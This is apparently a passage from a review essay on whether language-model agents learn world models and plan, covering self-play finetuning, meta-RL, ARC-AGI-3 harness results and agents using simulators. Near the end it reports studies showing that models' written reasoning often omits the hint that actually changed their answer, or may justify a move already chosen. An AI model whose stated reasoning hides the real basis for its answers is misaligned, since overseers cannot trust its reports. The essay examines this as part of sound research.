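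Predicting an environment bears more directly on the question than solving equations does. *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL* (2025) trained a small Qwen model to play text versions of Sokoban and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. With reinforcement learning alone, the model succeeded on 25.6% of Sokoban levels and scored 22.1% on FrozenLake. When it was first trained to describe the current state and predict the next one, using its own games as examples, the same reinforcement learning raised these results to 59.8% and 70.9%. Reward alone evidently hadn't taught this model to predict the game as well as it could have, though the model was small and its training limited, so the result doesn't show that reward alone never would. The Alchemy agent similarly improved once it also had to report what was on the table.

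### Training across several attempts

Most reinforcement learning for language models scores each attempt separately, so it gives an agent no reason to explore in one attempt to do better in a later one. Suppose an agent gets three attempts at a task. If it plays its best guess each time, it succeeds 40% of the time, for an expected total of 1.2 successes. If it uses the first attempt to find out how the task works, it fails that attempt but has a 90% chance of succeeding on each of the other two, for an expected total of 1.8. Training that scores attempts separately still discourages the exploratory attempt, because that attempt fails.

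*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduces LaMer, a training method in which an agent attempts the same task several times in a row and an early attempt gets credit for success in later ones. The agent writes a reflection after each attempt and keeps it in its context. Duan and colleagues used the same arrangement in their mazes, but with an untrained network instead of a pretrained language model. Agents trained with LaMer did between 11% and 19% better than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban, Minesweeper and a simulated shopping website. They also tried more varied approaches and coped better with harder or unfamiliar tasks.

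*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) widened the range of tasks instead. The researchers generated text games of deduction and trial and error, then trained a model to prefer its more successful attempts over its less successful ones. The model became better at gathering information in kinds of tasks it had not been trained on, without further weight updates.

As with AdA, both studies measured how well the agents explored and adapted, not whether they planned.

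### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test because a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game is a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells that changes when the player presses a key or clicks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark is meant to test exploring, modelling the game, working out a goal, and planning how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

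Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best official score for a language model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

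The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other kind, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives more recent scores for the standard harness, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists the highest scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
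|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what the model can retain between moves. OpenAI had made this point in July. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and its oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount it wrote to about a sixth. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out such settings to keep the comparison between companies fair.

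The experiment shows how much the inner loop depends on memory, but not whether the model needed memory more to store the rules it had inferred or to store an unfinished plan.

Astra's play gives more direct evidence of a world model. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A written rule such as "pressing left moves the block until it meets a wall" is part of a world model in the strict sense because it predicts the effect of an action. Astra had to form such rules while playing the game.

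Zeng and colleagues built a harness that instructs a model to write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. The system replayed games on which it had scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Sol's weights didn't change, so it could evidently have done much better in July if it had worked this way. GPT-6 Astra did well without being told to write a simulator, perhaps because of more reinforcement learning, better pretraining, or both.

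Openly available models can also learn rules by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its guesses with short series of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Running on one graphics card, the agent scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard. One of the selected entries switched to weights trained with reinforcement learning after six hours, but Frieder credits the result to a combination of many choices.

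These scores show that current language models can build a model of an unfamiliar game and use it to act well, which sceptics in early 2026 had reason to doubt. But no scores are reported for the same models before reinforcement learning, so the results can't show that reinforcement learning produced the ability.

### How many times a model has to see a rule

A game score depends on both learning the rules and finding the goal. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues separated the two in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (November 2026). They identified 69 recurring rules in 20 public ARC-AGI-3 games and had a model predict the next frame at every step of 279 recordings of people playing. They scored only the cells that a given rule changed, because a model that copies the previous frame gets 98.8% of all cells right.

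An *exposure* is one occurrence of a rule. A model passes a rule once its average accuracy over all exposures so far reaches 70% and never falls below it again. This measure lags behind what the model has learned. If a model gets the first two exposures completely wrong and every later one right, its average after n exposures is (n − 2)/n, which doesn't reach 70% until the seventh.

The study's main system, WARC, is a small vision transformer that had already trained on other games and kept adjusting its weights after every step. It passed on only about a fifth of the rules within ten exposures, half within 36, and 62% within 100. With its weights frozen, it failed on 95.7% of them. WARC isn't a language model, and it learned by prediction rather than reward. The only language model in the study, Qwen3.8-Flash, received the frames as text and learned only through its context. It was the best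 of the alternatives to WARC but passed on less than half as many rules within 100 exposures.

Language models don't necessarily need dozens of exposures to learn each rule. Qwen3.8-Flash had to predict whole frames, which an agent writing rules in words doesn't have to do, and the study didn't include the strongest models. A model that finishes nearly every level in fewer actions than the median person has probably learned most rules from far fewer exposures.

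Onoda and colleagues also measured how much a world model helps an agent that can't plan very well. They attached WARC to a simple explorer, which used it to look up to two steps ahead for actions with novel results. The explorer's score rose from 0.17 to 0.52 on a scale of 0 to 100. With a perfect simulator in place of WARC, the explorer could predict what each action would do but had no information about the goal. Its score reached only 1.44, and it still failed to finish any level in four of the 20 games.

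### Agents that misuse a perfect simulator

Language models have had trouble using perfect simulators too. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the option of trying out an action in a simulator before taking it. In four tasks, including FrozenLake and Sokoban, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The table gives the results for five of the models, averaged over these tasks.

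| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine did worse with the simulator available. When using it was compulsory, average performance fell on every task. GPT-5 did improve on FrozenLake, from 77% to 89%, and on Sokoban, from 6% to 14%, but did slightly worse on navigation.

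The agents often simulated just one future instead of comparing several, or kept replanning without making progress. Those that called the simulator more often also tended to fail more often. That correlation is weak evidence that simulating caused the failures, since an agent will ask for more simulations on a hard level, but the compulsory condition doesn't have this problem. In a second set of tasks, made up of questions about pictures, the simulator was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it. The models that did mostly used it to confirm an answer they already favoured, and a vague request could produce a plausible video of the wrong answer.

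Jensen and colleagues' maze agent used its simulator well because reinforcement learning had taught it when a rollout was worth the time. The language models had only instructions and a few demonstrations, so Qian and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to train agents that have access to the simulator, and penalizing needless calls to it. Their results show how models use an unfamiliar tool by default, but provide little evidence about what models could learn through training.

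The newest model they tested was GPT-5, and they left out Claude and Gemini because of cost. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly updates these results with an agent based on Gemma 4. The agent received predictions about its next step without having to request them. Perfect predictions improved its choice of actions, but unreliable ones made its choices worse than having no predictions. The paper's own system therefore withholds low-confidence predictions and corrects its notes whenever a prediction turns out wrong. Agents that used it succeeded more often than agents with other predictive systems.

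This suggests that a newer model can use good foresight when someone else decides when to provide it. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, GPT-6 Astra went further by writing its own rules and planning with them. Such a model probably no longer does worse with a perfect simulator than without one, but testing this would require repeating the January experiment on current models.

### Whether written reasoning is planning

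A language model that writes "if I push the box right it will be stuck, so I'll go round and push it down" appears to satisfy Bush and colleagues' definition. It describes two possible sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of one and rejects it for that reason. It does this after seeing the board and before making a move, so the timing also fits the definition. The definition doesn't require the plan to be hidden inside the network. Each written word becomes input for the next, so the text can carry an unfinished calculation, as the Sokoban network's memory does.

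Writing out a plan counts as planning only if the plan influences the action. This is doubtful, because a model might choose a move first and then write a justification. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, then checking whether the final answer changed. It usually did on some tasks and hardly ever did on others, so how much the answer depended on the written steps varied by task.

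A model's reasoning can also affect its answer without mentioning the main cause of that answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on questions with added hints about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Many of these multiple-choice questions could be answered without much reasoning, whereas a model that has to track a dozen moving blocks relies more on its written reasoning.

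On ARC-AGI-3, how much GPT-6 Astra needs extended reasoning depends on the harness. In the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored over 98% at both settings, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. So the model can play these games almost perfectly without extended private reasoning before each move, as long as it keeps a good record of the game. It may plan in the brief text that accompanies its moves, or within the network, where the planning wouldn't appear in the transcript. Or it may need little planning once it has understood a game.

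Behaviour alone won't show whether an agent is model-based or model-free. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes counting an agent as model-based if it identifies an error and switches strategy, and as model-free if it repeats the failed call. But an agent that chooses between two doors by the rule "switch after a loss" also changes course after an error, without predicting anything. A language model trained on thousands of debugging sessions could likewise have learned which fix usually follows which error message.

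The models' notes allow a better test. In the standard harness, a model carries its knowledge of a game from move to move as text, and an experimenter could change one line of that text, such as from "red tiles block the player" to "the player can cross red tiles". A model that plans with its notes should then start choosing routes across the red tiles, including routes it has never tried, until a red tile blocks it and it corrects the line.
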